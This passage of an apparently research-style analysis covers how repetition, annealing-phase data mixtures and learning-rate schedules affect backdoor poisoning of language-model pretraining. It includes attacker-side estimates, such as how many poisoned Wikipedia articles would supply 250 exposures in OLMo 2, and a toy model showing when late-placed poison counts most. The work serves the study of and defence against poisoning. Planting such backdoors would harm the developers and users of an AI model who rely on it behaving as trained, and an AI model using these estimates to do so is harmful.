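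Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats more directly. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for one to 16 epochs and tested how well each predicted unseen text. They then estimated how much fresh text would have produced the same result in a single epoch, and used this to calculate the average worth of a repeated token, which corresponds to η in the table above.

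A second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 times as much as fresh text. This agrees with the earlier finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that up to about four epochs are nearly as good as new data. Beyond that, the value of repeats depended on the number of training tokens per parameter. By the eighth epoch, the average repeat was worth nothing or did harm at five tokens per parameter, but was still worth about 0.65 times as much as fresh text at 300. The average repeat fell to half the value of fresh text at four or five epochs in runs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and at about ten epochs in runs with 300.

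Current recipes are well past that range. The smaller Olmo 3 model trained on about 850 tokens per parameter. If a poisoned page with seven copies kept at least the 0.65 that Chai and Xiong measured at eight epochs, it would be worth at least 4.9 fresh ones, and about 51 such pages would reach the threshold of 250. This estimate assumes that a result for ordinary text in small models also holds for poison in a larger one.

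Upweighting also repeats only part of the training data, whereas these runs repeated all of it. When Chai and Xiong mixed a repeated subset with fresh text, the damage was about a quarter of what their formula for full repetition predicted, which suggests a smaller discount for upweighted sources. They also found that, for the same number of repeats, training on fewer texts four times each was worse than training on more texts twice each, but only by 0.004 bits per byte.

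The spacing of repeats mattered much more. Training on the same portion of text several times in a row raised the error on unseen text by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with returning to it once per epoch. Spreading repeats evenly, as the Soofi S developers did, therefore keeps more of their value.

The effect of repetition also depends on the type of text. In tests on a 59-million-parameter model, heavy repetition raised error most on GitHub code, where error after 16 epochs was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point. Error on books did not rise. Model developers often repeat code in training, so the discount for repeated copies may be steeper in one of the sources where an attacker would get the most exposures.

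Heavy repetition can also damage the whole model. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, found that repeating even a small fraction of the data many times can badly degrade performance, and that it harms internal mechanisms linked to generalisation. More recently, Chudnovsky and colleagues varied the number of repeats while holding constant the computing power used on repeated data. A moderately sized set repeated a moderate number of times did more harm than a large set repeated a few times or a small set repeated very often. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that models still learn something from repeated tokens, but that repetition also causes overfitting, and the resulting harm grows faster than the number of repeats. This harm was greater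 for larger models and smaller sets of unique text.

Poisoned documents are too few to cause damage on this scale. With seven copies of each, Souly and colleagues' 250 documents would total fewer than three million tokens in a corpus of trillions. Wei and colleagues saw no loss of general ability when inserted copies made up 0.08% of a model's training tokens.

It is unclear whether η would be higher or lower for poison than for ordinary text. These studies compare a repeated document with a new one that covers something else. Poisoned documents for one backdoor all have roughly the same content, so a new one may add little that a copy does not, which would make the discount milder for poison. But this reasoning assumes that the model learns the same thing from a copy as from a new document, and research on memorisation gives reasons to doubt that.

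### Memorisation and the number of copies

Wei and colleagues trained the *Hubble* models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, invented biographies, exam questions and other texts, and randomly chose whether each would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Random assignment matters because a text that appears often on the web may also be easier to memorise for other reasons.

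One of their tests measures how well the model's prediction error separates texts it trained on from texts it did not. In the table, 0.5 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The figures are for the smaller model trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies in training | Passages from little-known books | Biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
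| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The effect of exact copies clearly accumulates, and memorisation was still increasing between 64 and 256 copies. But this model had barely memorised anything after three to seven exposures, which is what an upweighted document typically gets. Larger models and smaller corpora lower the number of copies needed. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could supply a missing detail from a biography with almost perfect accuracy after 16 copies, if the prompt contained most of the rest.

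These curves can't show how much less a repeated copy of a poison counts than a separate poison, because memorisation and backdoors respond differently to the size of the corpus. At the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than models trained on 100 billion, but Souly and colleagues' backdoors did not weaken as the clean corpus grew. The comparison is inexact because the two teams measured different things, but it suggests that learning a backdoor involves more than memorising its documents.

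A backdoor also has to work on prompts the attacker never wrote, and in *Hubble*, exact copies did little to help models generalize in this way. Inserting exam questions raised accuracy on those questions but mostly did not change performance on unseen questions from the same exams. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out who or what a sentence refers to, the models did worse on inserted questions presented in a new format than on questions they had never seen. In one version of the test, accuracy in the new format fell as the number of copies of each question rose.

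Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases, replacing the copies of each biography with an equal number of different versions. When the prompt contained the whole biography except one detail, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies chose the right answer 100% of the time, and the one trained on paraphrases 89%. When the prompt gave only the person's name, the paraphrase model was more accurate if it had trained on many versions, although this depended on the test format, and the smaller model could not produce the facts from a name at all. Training on paraphrased exam questions did not help either model answer the originals.

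### Evidence from backdoors

Each poisoned document in the 250-document experiments combined a different opening of clean text with different random gibberish, and only the trigger stayed the same. Across many documents, the trigger is therefore the one reliable sign that gibberish follows. In copies of a single document, the opening predicts the gibberish just as well, so a model might learn to produce it only when the opening and the trigger appear together. An attacker using 74 different Wikipedia articles would still provide plenty of variety. The risk that the model learns something too narrow would be greater with a handful of documents and dozens of copies.

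Variety probably matters more when the behaviour is harder. Hu and colleagues varied the subjects and styles of their poisoned documents. Their trigger was a certain kind of naturally occurring file path. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command for 92.2% of prompts with paths from the poisoned documents and 92.0% of prompts with new paths, so it had learned the general pattern. The team didn't train a model on repeated copies for comparison, so the result does not prove that variety was responsible.

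*Pick Your Poison* (2026) comes closer to testing variety, though its attacker chooses a small set of poisoned examples. Sets that covered different topics produced stronger backdoors than sets chosen for relevance alone. The paper's explanation is that redundant examples push the model's weights in the same direction without helping the backdoor work on other prompts. An exact copy is the most redundant example possible, so this explanation supports an *r* below 1.

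The closest evidence that repeating poisoned samples strengthens an attack comes from post-training. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) examines a method in which a student model writes answers and learns to match a teacher model's predictions for them. With ten poisoned samples and a student and teacher of 3 billion parameters each, the attack success rate rose from near zero after eight epochs to about 67% after 16, although no new poisoned samples were added. With 7 billion parameters each, the rate reached 27%. When the student and teacher differed in size, the rate stayed near zero throughout.

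In the 3-billion-parameter case, more exposures to the same ten samples succeeded where 80 exposures had failed, so repeats are not always worthless. But estimating *r* would require a comparison with 160 different samples seen once each. The student also writes its own answers during training, so the text that follows a repeated prompt may differ each time, whereas in pretraining it would be identical. Repetition does not always work even in post-training. When Clarke and colleagues trained for longer on their poisoned number lists alone, the hidden German behaviour did not appear.

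For a simple behaviour such as gibberish, a discount factor close to 1 is plausible over three or four exposures, meaning that each repeat counts almost as much as a new document. This is because early repeats of ordinary text keep most of their value, and the attacker would still have dozens of different documents. Copies may be worth much less for a command that has to work across many kinds of request. Both judgements are inferences from related research.

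Researchers could measure *r* by keeping the number of exposures near 250 and changing only how many documents provide them, for example 250 documents seen once, 125 seen twice and 36 seen seven times. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) notes that scarce sources often repeat less in small test runs than in the full run. A copy of GPT-3's training at a tenth of the length, with the same weights and sources, would cover only 0.34 epochs of Wikipedia and contain no repeats. Shrinking every source by the same factor would preserve them.

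## What happens in the annealing phase

A source's weight can also change during training. Many developers use a broad mixture for most of a run, then switch to a smaller and more carefully chosen one while they lower the learning rate towards zero. This final stage is called the annealing phase, after the slow cooling of metal or glass. Developers often call it mid-training, but that term is broader. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, note that some developers use the term for adding multilingual text and longer documents, and others for annealing.

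The annealing mixture is usually much smaller than the corpus before it, so each document makes up a larger share of the text at that point in training. The near-constant-number result concerns how many times the model trains on a document rather than the document's share of a phase, so a larger share does not necessarily mean that an attacker needs fewer poisoned documents.

### How the learning rate falls

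Many recipes use a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate rises briefly and then follows the falling half of a cosine curve. The developer has to fix the length of the run in advance, because the length determines the shape of the curve. The warmup-stable-decay schedule avoids this. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) credits it to the team behind MiniCPM, a small language model from 2024. If *t* is the number of tokens processed so far, the schedule is

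η(*t*) = η_max × *t* ÷ *W* during warmup, up to *W* tokens

η(*t*) = η_max during the stable stage, from *W* to *S* tokens

η(*t*) = η_max × *g*(*x*) during the decay, where *x* = (*t* − *S*) ÷ (*T* − *S*)

Here *T* is the total length of the run, and *g* falls from 1 to zero or close to it. With a linear decay, *g*(*x*) = 1 − *x*. Nvidia used *g*(*x*) = 1 − √*x* for the model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). A quarter of the way through the phase, this decay brings the learning rate down to about half of its peak, while a linear decay would bring it down to three quarters.

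*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, explains that developers can take any checkpoint from the stable stage and finish it with a short decay, so they don't have to decide in advance when training will end. The start of the decay is also a convenient time to change the data.

Some developers use other schedules to lower the learning rate. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3's predecessor, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) planned a cosine schedule of 5 trillion tokens, as they describe in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*. They cut it off at about 4 trillion, where the learning rate works out to roughly a fifth of its peak, and then lowered the rate linearly to zero. *Jais 2* (2026), on a family of Arabic and English models, describes a single linear decay from the end of warmup to the end of the run. The data mixture changed for the last 10% of training, when the rate had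 already fallen to about a tenth of its peak.

Final learning rates differ too. The OLMo 2 and Jais 2 schedules end at zero. Nemotron 3 Ultra's ends at 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and Index SLM's at 5 × 10⁻⁶, both 1% of the peak. *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025), which describes a Tencent model, also reports a final rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, reached by a fast cosine decay. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a decay that stops at 4 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the peak. The learning rate applied to a document in the late mixture can therefore be anywhere from the full peak to almost zero, depending on the recipe and on where in the phase the document falls.

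Pretraining does not always end with the annealing phase. Tencent trained Hunyuan-TurboS on another 50 billion tokens, at a constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, to extend the amount of text it can process at once. Three quarters of that data consisted of short texts. Nvidia added a similar stage for Nemotron 3 Ultra at the model's final learning rate.

### Why developers save good text for the end

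In *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that developers switch to curated data partly because more web text adds little after trillions of tokens. They also argue that smaller steps reduce the noise in each update and let the model converge. Good text is scarce, so developers prefer to use it when they expect it to help most.

Walsh and colleagues separated the effect of the learning rate decay from the effect of the data. They took a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more while the learning rate fell to zero, using a different data mixture in each run.

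| Late mixture | Multiple-choice tasks | Tasks with written answers | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before the phase) | 69.6 | 63.2 | 28.5 |
| Sample of the ordinary pretraining mixture | 74.0 | 64.5 | 27.0 |
| Filtered web, reference text, instructions and mathematics | 75.7 | 70.2 | 46.5 |

Most of the improvement on multiple-choice tasks came without changing the data. The curated mixture accounted for most of the gain on written answers and all of the gain in mathematics. Another test compared four peak learning rates. The higher rates led to a worse training loss before the decay, but the four runs were almost equal after it.

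This comparison is unusual. In the Agaram run, the learning rate, data mixture and sequence length all changed at once, and *Agaram 2.5B* notes that the sudden drop in training loss cannot show how much each change contributed.

Domain upsampling means raising the share of chosen subjects near the end of training. *Jais 2* credits the idea to Blakeney and colleagues (2024). Its developers tested the method on models with 2.7 billion parameters, changing the data mixture for the last 10% of the run. The mixture they chose raised mathematics from 20% to 40% of the data and reduced Arabic and general web text. Average accuracy rose by only 0.14 points in Arabic and 0.21 in English, and the mathematics score fell from 3.4% to 2.4%. *Jais 2* also reports overall improvements of 5–9%, but its printed results are much weaker evidence for the method than those from OLMo 2.

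Developers also use the phase to prepare a model for post-training. Tencent moved much of its instruction data into annealing, which reduced the amount needed in fine-tuning. Ettinger and colleagues compared 100-billion-token runs with and without instructions and worked examples of reasoning. Including them raised the average score from 48.8 to 50.7 and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7, before any post-training.

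### What goes into the late mixture

The annealing phases in early descriptions vary widely in length. Mo and colleagues list 20 billion tokens for MiniCPM, after a trillion tokens of general training. For Meta's largest Llama 3 model, they list only the final 40 million tokens of a run of about 15 trillion, with more weight on the best sources. The late stage of Nvidia's older Nemotron-4 used a trillion tokens, mostly from text already used in training, with the better sources reweighted, and a smaller part introduced questions and answers.

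Olmo 3's late mixture is the best documented. It has 100 billion tokens: 27.5% web pages, 20% code, 19% mathematics, 14% questions and answers, 8% reasoning traces, 6% instructions and 5% PDFs. About 58% of the mixture is synthetic, mostly text that another language model wrote or rewrote.

Ettinger and colleagues kept some web text and PDFs from the main stage to avoid an abrupt change in the data, but they used very little of what was available. They drew 22.4 billion tokens from a pool of 1.32 trillion tokens of highly rated crawled pages. A page that appeared up to seven times in the main stage therefore had about a 1.7% chance of appearing in the annealing phase. By contrast, they used 96% of a separate new crawl of scientific and educational sites that started from hand-compiled lists.

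This mixture has no separate entry for Wikipedia, but it includes 3 billion tokens of reading-comprehension questions that a language model generated from Wikipedia passages. The Olmo 3 team also turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions. When documents are rewritten like this, poison in them affects the annealing phase only to the extent that it survives the rewriting. A false claim might survive more easily than a meaningless trigger string, though this is an inference.

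Most other recent recipes also mix old and new material. Tencent used high-quality pretraining data, code, mathematics, instructions and synthetic text for Hunyuan-TurboS, and considered the retained pretraining data critical. It also kept some crawled text to prevent the model from writing exam questions when it should continue ordinary prose. Nvidia cut the share of filtered and synthetic web text in Nemotron 3 Ultra from about 49% to 38% for the second phase and gave more weight to PDFs. Its corpus also includes Wikipedia, Reddit data and synthetic examples in the style of fine-tuning data.

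Droste and colleagues annealed Soofi S on a mix of the best web pages, code, mathematics, reasoning and instructions, and raised German to 15.3% of the mix. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a decay phase of 1.4 trillion tokens with strictly filtered web pages, scientific text, PDFs and synthetic data.

*Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes models that trained on four passes over 570 billion tokens of filtered web crawl, then switched to 1.26 trillion tokens of mostly code, mathematics and synthetic text. In this second pool, 27.8% of the data was in the style of fine-tuning examples, and only about 2% was natural web pages. The models would have trained on a poisoned web page four times in the main stage and probably never afterwards.

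Some developers leave synthetic text out of late mixtures. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) describes adapting an Nvidia model to Indian languages. The developers gave synthetic translations and rewrites less weight in broad training and excluded them from the annealing phase. Instruction data is also optional. The Index SLM team trained one version of its model with instruction data in the 400-billion-token decay and one without, and noted that public reports rarely state whether pretraining includes such data.

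The table compares the lengths of the two stages for models with published figures for both.

| Model | Tokens before the phase | Tokens in the phase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM (2024) | 1 trillion | 20 billion | 50 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters (2025) | 3.90 trillion | 50 billion | 78 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (2025) | 16 trillion | 300 billion | 53 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters (2025) | 5.93 trillion | 100 billion | 59 |
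| Agaram (2026) | 43.5 billion | 6.5 billion | 6.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, Indic version (2026) | 974.5 billion | 194.9 billion | 5.0 |
| Soofi S (2026) | about 20 trillion | about 6.58 trillion | 3.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | 15 trillion | 5 trillion | 3.0 |
| Loopie (2026) | 2.28 trillion | 1.26 trillion | 1.8 |

In these examples, the 2026 phases take up a much larger share of the training run than the earlier ones. Nine models are too few to establish a trend, and Nemotron-4 already had a long phase, but the final mixture is clearly not always small in modern training.

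### Density and exposure

If the model trains for *e* epochs on a source with *n* poisoned documents, the number of exposures is *n* × *e*, as before. The density of the poison, meaning its share of the phase's tokens, also depends on the average length of the documents, *L*, and the length of the phase, *T*:

density = *n* × *e* × *L* ÷ *T*

If the same source appears in a main stage (1) and a late phase (2), its density changes by a factor of

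(*e*₂ ÷ *e*₁) × (*T*₁ ÷ *T*₂)

The second part is the ratio in the table. If a document appears once in each stage of OLMo 2's training, its share of the data is 78 times higher in the late phase, although the number of exposures is the same. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, its share would be only three times higher. If the absolute number of exposures determines whether a backdoor works, the higher share alone does not help the attacker.

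The makeup of individual training steps helps explain why density could matter so little. OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model processed about 4.2 million tokens per step, so a typical poisoned document from Souly and colleagues' experiments, at 1,680 tokens, would fill 0.04% of a batch in either stage. Only the spacing between poisoned documents would differ. If 250 such documents each appeared once in the main stage, one would turn up about every 3,700 steps, or 15.6 billion tokens. In the late phase, one would turn up about every 48 steps, or 200 million tokens.

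In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the gap between exposures to poisoned documents made no visible difference across the range tested, which ended at about a billion tokens. The gap in OLMo 2's late phase falls inside that range, so the closest available evidence suggests that packing the same documents more tightly would not strengthen a simple backdoor. The gap in its main stage is 15.6 billion tokens, far outside the range. A model might forget more between exposures that far apart, in which case closer spacing would strengthen the backdoor. The experiments also never confined the poison to a final decay.

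A small experiment by Walsh and colleagues gives similar evidence for ordinary data during a decay. They mixed about 200 million tokens of mathematics with two amounts of web text, so that mathematics made up 35% of the shorter run and about 12% of the longer one. Accuracy on 200 grade-school problems rose from 28.5% to 63.5% in the shorter run and to 61.0% in the longer one, a difference of five problems between the two runs. Cutting the density of mathematics to about a third made little difference when the amount stayed fixed.

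Repeating the mathematics data didn't help much either. Two copies raised accuracy to 66%, and four copies gave 65%. The model may have already learned most of what it could from one copy. Extra exposures might matter more to an attacker whose poison hasn't yet appeared often enough to work. The experiment also measured a skill that the developers wanted, with no trigger involved.

Density could matter more for attacks that depend on the share of poisoned data, such as lowering a model's general quality. A few hundred documents might then have more effect in a short final phase than in the main corpus. In Llama 3, an extreme case, Souly and colleagues' 250 documents would fill about 1% of the last 40 million tokens. But any particular web page would be unlikely to end up in such a small sample, and it is unknown whether these attacks depend on the poisoned share of the final phase or of the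 whole run.

### A worked example with OLMo 2

Walsh and colleagues published how much of each source they used, so exposures can be calculated for OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model. The main stage made about one pass through a 3.90-trillion-token corpus that included 3.71 trillion tokens of web pages and 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

For the late phase, the team filtered the web pages down to 752 billion tokens, about a fifth of the original, and sampled 3.23% of those, but used all of Wikipedia. Wikipedia's share of the training tokens therefore rose from about 0.1% to 7.1%, even though the model saw each article only once in each stage.

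The last two columns of the table show how many poisoned documents would provide 250 exposures. The first of these weights both stages equally and counts each repeat as a full exposure. The second counts only exposures in the late phase.

| Source | Exposures per document, main stage | Exposures per document, late phase | Documents needed, both stages | Documents needed, late phase only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
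| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 1 | 1 | 125 | 250 |
| Academic papers | 1 | 0.05 | about 238 | about 4,900 |
| Web pages that pass the late filter | 1 | 0.03 | about 242 | about 7,700 |
| All web pages | 1 | 0.007 | about 248 | about 38,000 |
| Stack Exchange questions and answers | 0 | 1 | 250 | 250 |

The zero for Stack Exchange means it was not a separate source in the main stage. The general crawl may have contained some of its pages.

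If every exposure counts equally, the late phase halves the number of poisoned Wikipedia articles an attacker needs, because it adds a second exposure to each article. It barely helps an attacker who uses web pages, because few web pages reach the late mixture. An attacker using Stack Exchange would still need 250 documents, even though each would be 78 times denser in the late phase than a document seen once in the main stage.

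A longer late phase can provide more exposures to each article. Walsh and colleagues made a 300-billion-token version of the late mixture for their larger models and included Wikipedia four times in it. They had already trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens from the main corpus, or about 1.3 epochs. With the longer phase added, the model would have seen an average article about 5.3 times, so about 47 poisoned articles would supply 250 exposures. The attacker would need fewer articles than with the 50-billion-token version, even though each would make up a smaller share of the late phase.

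The team made the final 13-billion-parameter model by averaging the weights from this run and three others, each of which annealed the model on 100 billion tokens and used Wikipedia once. For the smaller model, they averaged three runs on the same 50 billion tokens in different orders. Exposures in separate runs do not simply add up, because no single run receives all of them. A backdoor that appeared in only one run might weaken in the average, while one that every run learned might survive. The OLMo 2 experiments measured only how averaging affects ordinary performance.

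The table's last column matters if a late exposure has more effect than an early one. In the extreme case, where the model forgets everything it learned from poisoned documents in the main stage, the average Wikipedia article would be worth about 150 times as much to an attacker as the average web page, compared with only about twice as much if all exposures counted equally.

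## How learning rate and forgetting change the effect of timing

A model that sees a poisoned document late in training has less time to forget it, but the learning rate is usually lower by then, so the document changes the weights less. Which effect is stronger depends on the learning rate schedule.

### A toy model of timing

A simple formula can illustrate the trade-off, though nobody has fitted it to poisoning data. Suppose a document changes the weights in proportion to the learning rate at that step. Each later step then wears away part of the change, in proportion to its own learning rate. For a document seen *u* steps before the end of training, the remaining contribution is

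*c*(*u*) = η(*u*) × exp(−λ × *S*(*u*))

Here η(*u*) is the learning rate when the model sees the document, *S*(*u*) is the sum of the learning rates of all later steps, and λ controls how fast the model forgets.

If the learning rate stays at η₀, then *S*(*u*) = η₀*u*, and the last document contributes the most. With λη₀ = 0.001, a document loses half its effect about every 690 steps.

If the rate instead falls in a straight line from η₀ to zero over *T* steps, then η(*u*) = η₀*u* ÷ *T*. The later rates add up to about η₀*u*² ÷ 2*T*, which gives

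*c*(*u*) = η₀ × (*u* ÷ *T*) × exp(−λη₀*u*² ÷ 2*T*)

Earlier steps have a higher learning rate, but more of their effect is forgotten by the end of training. A step's contribution is largest at *u* = √(*T* ÷ λη₀) steps before the end. For *T* = 10,000 and λη₀ = 0.001, that is about 3,160 steps before the end, when the learning rate is 32% of its starting value. The table gives contributions as multiples of η₀.

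| Steps before the end | Constant rate | Linear decay to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 3,160 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | below 0.001 | 0.01 |

Averaged over the whole run, a document contributes about 0.10 under either schedule. A perfectly timed document therefore contributes about ten times the average under a constant learning rate, but only about twice the average under linear decay.

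The formula for the peak applies only if the decay lasts longer than 1 ÷ λη₀ steps, which is 1,000 in this example. In a shorter decay, documents seen as the decay begins contribute the most.

Attackers can rarely choose the step at which a model trains on their text, but they may be able to use a source that developers save for the end. The next table shows how much exposures in the last tenth of training contribute under four schedules of 10,000 steps, again with λη₀ = 0.001 and ignoring warmup.

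| Schedule | Share of all contributions from the last tenth | Worth of a late exposure compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Linear decay to zero over the whole run | 5% | 0.5 |
| Cosine decay to a tenth of the peak | 10% | 1.0 |
| Constant, then linear decay to zero over the last tenth | 39% | 3.9 |
| Constant throughout | 63% | 6.3 |

Placing poisoned data late in training can help or hinder an attacker, depending on the learning rate schedule. Suppose an attack needs 250 exposures when they are spread evenly over training, and that their contributions add up. If all the exposures fell in the last tenth of training, the attacker would need about 510 with a learning rate that decays linearly over the whole run, but only about 64 if the decay starts only at the beginning of that tenth.

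These numbers depend on three simplifications. The calculation leaves out the adaptive optimisers that developers use, which rescale each update. It assumes that forgetting is exponential. It also treats every document separately, although a poisoned document may have more or less effect if the language model has already seen others like it.

### The formula and real optimisers

Most developers train language models with AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the size of each weight's update using running averages of recent gradients. AdamW also shrinks all weights slightly at every step, which is known as weight decay. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, showed that the final weights are a weighted average of all the updates made during training. Update *i* counts with weight

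*c*ᵢ = η*ᵢ*λ × the product of (1 − ηⱼλ) over all later steps *j*

where λ is now the strength of weight decay. Because ηⱼλ is small, 1 − ηⱼλ is almost equal to exp(−ηⱼλ), so this is the toy formula multiplied by λ. An adaptive optimiser therefore does not by itself invalidate the toy model. But the formula takes the updates as given, when in fact each one depends on the state of the model at that point.

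The value of 0.001 for λη₀ keeps the arithmetic simple but is higher than in typical training. Bergsma and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 in their main 610-million-parameter experiments. The learning rate tuned on a smaller model had a peak of 0.002, which gives λη₀ = 0.0002. With the same weight decay, a peak of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, as in Nemotron 3 Ultra, would give 0.000025. An update would then take about 40,000 steps at the peak rate to fade to 37% of its original weight. In a 10,000-step decay from that peak, the formula would give the most weight to text at the start of the decay.

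The team measured each finished model's error on its training batches, in their original order, to see which text it fitted best. Models trained at a constant learning rate, or with a decay to a tenth of the peak, fitted the last batches unusually well. Models trained with a linear decay to zero best fitted batches slightly before the end. The toy model predicts this difference between a constant rate and a full decay.

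Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, made the same measurement in about 600 cases, for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters. The shape of the curve depended mainly on the learning rate schedule and on

τ = 1 ÷ (ηλ*T*)

where η is the peak rate and *T* is the number of steps in the whole run. For a linear decay to zero over that run, the toy model puts the peak at a fraction √τ of training before the end. In the experiments, the best-fitted text also came earlier when τ was larger.

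But the AdamW weights alone gave early text too much influence. To predict the curves, Bergsma and colleagues combined them with the fraction of training completed, *t*:

predicted error = 1 − *c*^0.5 × *t*^*m*

Here the error and the weights are both on a relative scale, and the team fitted the exponent *m* to data. Their explanation is that the rest of the network keeps changing after an update, so an early update may later stop helping with the text that produced it. The predicted and measured curves correlated at about 0.98, even for models larger than those used to fit the formula for *m*.

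This correction moves the best position later. In the toy example, the best position is 32% of the run before the end without the correction, 21% before the end if *m* is 1, and about 9% if *m* is 5. The fitted *m* was higher for models trained on more tokens per parameter. For a 3.9-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, the predicted best position was about 97% of the way through pretraining. The toy model therefore probably underestimates how much a late document counts when the schedule decays over the whole run.

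### How quickly models forget new facts

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked forgetting step by step. They resumed training OLMo, an earlier model in the Allen Institute's series, from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They inserted 120 passages about invented people, governments and events into the training data. Each passage appeared once, ten times at intervals of 100 steps, or in ten different wordings at the same intervals.

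The team tested whether the model could complete sentences from the passages, complete paraphrases of them, and combine facts from several sentences. Each exposure raised the probability of the correct words within a few steps, and the gain then shrank until the next exposure. The share of the gain that remained, *R*, followed

change in *R* ≈ −*a* × log(*t*₂ ÷ *t*₁)

between *t*₁ and *t*₂ steps after the last peak. The model therefore lost about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Exponential forgetting with the toy example's constant rate would be much slower at first, with a loss of about 1% after ten steps and 63% after 1,000. Text from the last few steps may thus have an extra advantage that the toy model misses, while among older documents a difference of a few hundred steps matters less.

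Chang and colleagues also tested the link between forgetting and learning rate. For exact recall of repeated passages, the forgetting constant *a* was 0.26 at the earliest checkpoint, 0.25 at the middle one and 0.20 at the latest. When they used the same constant learning rate at all three checkpoints, the latest model no longer forgot more slowly than the earlier ones. They concluded that the lower rate late in training had protected the new facts. This supports the toy model's assumption that smaller later steps erase less.

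The pattern was weaker for passages that appeared in ten wordings. For exact recall, *a* went from 0.20 to 0.21 and then to 0.18. For combining facts, *a* rose from 0.14 to 0.19, so a later checkpoint did not reduce forgetting on every measure.

The immediate gain from an exposure to a new fact hardly depended on how much the model had already been trained, even at a constant learning rate. Later checkpoints were no better at learning new facts, so any advantage of late text has to come from the learning rate schedule and from how much training follows.

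The spacing between exposures could matter too. Chang and colleagues propose a "learnability threshold", the longest gap between exposures at which a model can still build up knowledge of a fact. With longer gaps, the model would forget everything it gained from one exposure before the next. If backdoors have a similar threshold and the gaps in OLMo 2's main stage exceed it, the closer spacing in its late phase would help an attacker even if the number of exposures stayed the same. But Souly and colleagues saw no such effect at the gaps they tested, and learning an invented fact is a different task from learning a backdoor.

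### Memorisation by position in training

Wei and colleagues trained a separate set of six *Hubble* models to see what a model retains of inserted texts at the end of a complete pretraining run. Each model had one billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. One received the inserted passages, biographies and exam questions only in the first half of training, another only in the second half, and the other four only in one quarter. The team compared these models with one that received the texts throughout.

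The final model showed no memorisation of texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training. Checkpoints from the middle of training show that the model had memorised these texts and gradually forgot them once the insertions stopped. When all the texts came in the last quarter, the model memorised more of them than when they were spread evenly through training, and researchers could extract more of them.

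With a linear decay to zero and the numbers used above, the toy model would give first-quarter texts about a fifth of the effect of evenly spread texts, and last-quarter texts about 1.1 times the effect of evenly spread texts. Both differences are in the right direction, but these numbers do not describe *Hubble*'s actual schedule. The learning rate can also change a great deal within a quarter of training, so the experiment can't show whether the very last documents count more or less than those shortly before them.

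Other evidence on the effect of training order conflicts. Bergsma and colleagues cite a 2023 study of the Pythia models that found memorised passages scattered almost at random through the training order. A later analysis of the same models found that memorisation did depend on order and learning rate. Bergsma and colleagues attribute the 2023 result to its test, which counted only passages the model could reproduce exactly and may be too crude to show gradual differences in what a model retains. That is plausible, though *Hubble* did find that timing affected extractable text, and its comparison is stronger because it controlled when the texts appeared.

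The choice of measure also matters for poisoning, because a backdoor either produces the attacker's behaviour or does not, and a small change in the probability of some words may not visibly affect that behaviour.

### Where curated text does the most good

Developers care more about useful skills than about memorised passages, so several teams have tested when to introduce their best data. Bergsma and colleagues trained models with 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, including 5 billion from a code-rich mixture. For each of three learning rate schedules, they trained ten models, each with the code-rich mixture in a different tenth of training. Under all three schedules, the models learned code best when the mixture was placed where the re-evaluation curve was lowest.

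One schedule kept the learning rate at its peak for 70% of training and then cut it to 1% of the peak. The code-rich text worked best before the cut, even though the error on new text fell quickly after the cut. In the toy formula, a document seen just before the cut contributes about 100 times as much as one seen just after it.

The team repeated the test with a model of 3.9 billion parameters that had finished its learning rate decay. They trained it on another 18 billion tokens, raising the learning rate again and then lowering it to zero, and inserted 1.3 billion tokens with extra mathematics either halfway through or at the very end. Inserting them halfway worked better at all three peak learning rates tested. The effects were small, and at the highest rate the model ended up worse on mathematical text than before the extra training, even with the halfway insertion.

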